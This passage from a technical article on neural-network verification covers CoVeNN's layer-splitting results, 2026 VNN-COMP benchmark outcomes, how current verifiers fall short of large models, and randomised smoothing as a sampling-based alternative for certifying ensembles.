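CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties, nearly seven times as many as NeuralSAT alone. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of networks, because Duong and colleagues looked for problems that existing tools could not solve. Of the 81 additional proofs, 64 concern networks on which neither competing tool proved anything. On the network with six residual blocks, CoVeNN did not need to divide the network and proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT.

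In a separate memory test, Duong and colleagues tried to prove ten properties of classifiers of increasing depth, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With three, six and nine residual blocks, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT each proved six, five and nine properties. α,β-CROWN matched them except at nine blocks, where it proved eight. With 12, 18 and 36 blocks, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on all ten properties, while CoVeNN proved seven, eight and six. Dividing the network by layer therefore let CoVeNN verify deeper classifiers, but it proved no more properties than NeuralSAT on those that already fitted in memory.

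Even when run in ordinary computer memory on a machine with 128 GB, the competing methods either were stopped by the operating system or took more than 30 minutes to compute a single set of bounds.

Refinement added 50 proofs, but none on the networks with 12 and 36 blocks. On the network with 18 blocks, it doubled the number of proofs from nine to 18, although it tightened only about 6% of the neurons and narrowed their ranges by about 5%. CoVeNN also has to limit how many neurons it tightens in each round. It proved 83 properties with a limit of 64, because it improved the bounds too slowly, and 91 or 92 with a limit of 256, because it often ran out of time.

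The underlying verifier also made a large difference. CoVeNN proved 59 properties when it used α,β-CROWN instead of NeuralSAT. Duong and colleagues attribute most of the gap to a type of layer in the VAEs that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations don't support. No tool proved or disproved the other 42 properties.

These experiments use single networks, but an engineer could apply CoVeNN to each member of an ensemble and, if the ensemble averages its members, add up the lower bounds from the final checks. Combining layer cuts with a joint query is more difficult. For example, the earlier pair of members has margins 4|x| − 1 and 3 − 4|x|, for x between −1 and 1. If the first block of each member computes |x|, a cut replaces the two outputs with separate values a and b, each between 0 and 1, and drops the constraint that they are equal. The average margin becomes 1 + 2a − 2b, which can fall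 to −1, although the true average is always 1.

Refinement can't fix this, because 0 to 1 is already the exact range of each value. The joint query no longer captures the fact that the members share an input, which was the reason for running it. To preserve that information, the verifier would have to pass on relations between the members' values as well as their ranges.

### The frontier in 2026

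The verification competition gives the broadest picture of what current tools can do. Ladner and colleagues list networks in the 2026 edition that range from about 100 parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts) to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, joined the competition in 2022, so the maximum size has not grown since. Participation has grown, however. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, while the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks.

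The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the winner, on six benchmarks. The third column shows how many input values can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
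| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries about image generators, but left 28 of 180 undecided for classifiers with at most 1.1 million parameters. Only five of the generators' inputs vary, which makes the input region much easier to divide.

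Verification of small networks has clearly improved. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance properties, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

Time limits partly explain the undecided queries. The rules generally allow six hours for a whole benchmark, and the CIFAR-100 queries had 100 seconds each. Even with 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries (about 5%) when the organisers tested it on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. They selected 60 queries of varying difficulty from these networks for the competition, and the winner settled 38.

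The competition also suggests how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, attacks the network to look for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, about 27%. On the collision-avoidance networks it proved 54 properties, while the winner proved 139. The winner also computes tighter bounds, uses a graphics card and took part in more benchmarks, so splitting accounts for only part of the difference.

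Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer that the organisers recorded as incorrect or missing a counterexample. Agate, which came last, had 955 such answers, partly because a late bug produced invalid counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Having no recorded errors does not prove that a tool is sound, because the true answer to a hard query is often unknown. Two benchmarks address this by including queries with known answers or counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

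The regular benchmarks include no ensembles. One application, a database index, originally used a tree of networks, similar to a cascade, in which the first network's output determines which network runs next. Current tools don't handle this kind of switching well, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace the tree.

### What separates these networks from large models

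The competition's largest networks are still small by current standards. Openly released language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. One with 400 billion would be about 2,900 times as large as VGGNet-16. It would also be a transformer, which has more complicated operations than a ReLU network.

The competition includes two image classifiers based on transformers, but they have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The classifiers label about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. NeuralSAT's developers have begun to work on GPT-style language models, in a September 2026 preprint that Ladner and colleagues cite.

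CoVeNN's deepest classifier doesn't close this gap either. It has over a million neurons but only 706,000 parameters, about 0.5% of VGGNet-16's total. Dividing a network by layer limits the memory needed for each block, but wider layers make each block larger, and more cuts make the bounds less precise. A model with thousands of times as many parameters would therefore make it harder both to fit each block in memory and to keep the bounds precise.

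Even when verification succeeds, local robustness covers only small changes to an input. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by about 0.00025 degrees. A certificate for such a region does not apply to an image taken from the other side of the room.

The sentence-classifier benchmark has a different limitation. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network classifies. The verifier checks only the small network, not the much larger language model. It covers inputs within the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of rewritten versions of the sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside that box.

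Verifiers can prove broader properties when a network has few inputs. The control systems benchmark covers every permitted state of each system instead of small regions around examples. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries, but these systems have two to six state variables.

### Sampling instead of proving

Randomised smoothing avoids most of these size limits because it only needs to run the ensemble on many noisy copies of the input, so the members can have any architecture. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of members and the time each takes to run, and there is no search over phases. Researchers have used it on full-size classifiers for ImageNet, the large photograph collection for which VGGNet-16 was designed.

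Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each input value. Let p be a lower limit on the probability that the ensemble chooses its leading class under this noise. If p is above one half, a standard result guarantees that the smoothed ensemble keeps its answer for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, because a normal variable has an 84% chance of being less than one standard deviation above its mean.

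If σ = 0.25 and all of 1,000 noisy copies give the same class, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies give the same class, the radius is about 0.95. With five members, the second calculation requires 500,000 network runs for one image. That is a lot of computation, but the engineer knows the amount in advance, which is rarely true of branch and bound.

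Ensembles suit this method because a vote tends to vary less under noise than a single member's prediction. If three members each choose the right class 80% of the time, independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With σ = 0.5, this raises the radius from 0.42 to 0.63. Real members receive the same noise and often make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. This effect probably helps explain why the smoothed ensemble of Sadig and colleagues had a higher certified accuracy than their single smoothed network.

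The guarantee is weaker than a proof in one respect, since the sampling may overestimate p. At 99.9% confidence, the expected number of false certificates in 10,000 is at most ten. If the estimate is right, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including the worst one an attacker could choose.

The certificate covers only the smoothed ensemble, so the deployed system has to add noise and take a vote over many runs for every answer. The noise usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and a larger σ gives larger radii but lowers accuracy more.

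When the limit on changes applies to each pixel value separately, the guarantee weakens as images grow, because changing each of d input values by up to ε can produce a change of Euclidean length ε√d. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of up to about 2.3/255 per value for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. This is close to the size of the regions that exact verifiers use. For VGGNet-16, whose inputs have 150,528 values, the same radius covers only about 0.33/255 per value.

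Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer another kind of probabilistic guarantee. They use conformal prediction, which estimates the range of a network's outputs from a sample of them. NNV's developers say this scales better to large networks and inputs than their exact methods. But the guarantee normally applies to inputs drawn at random, not to inputs chosen by an attacker.
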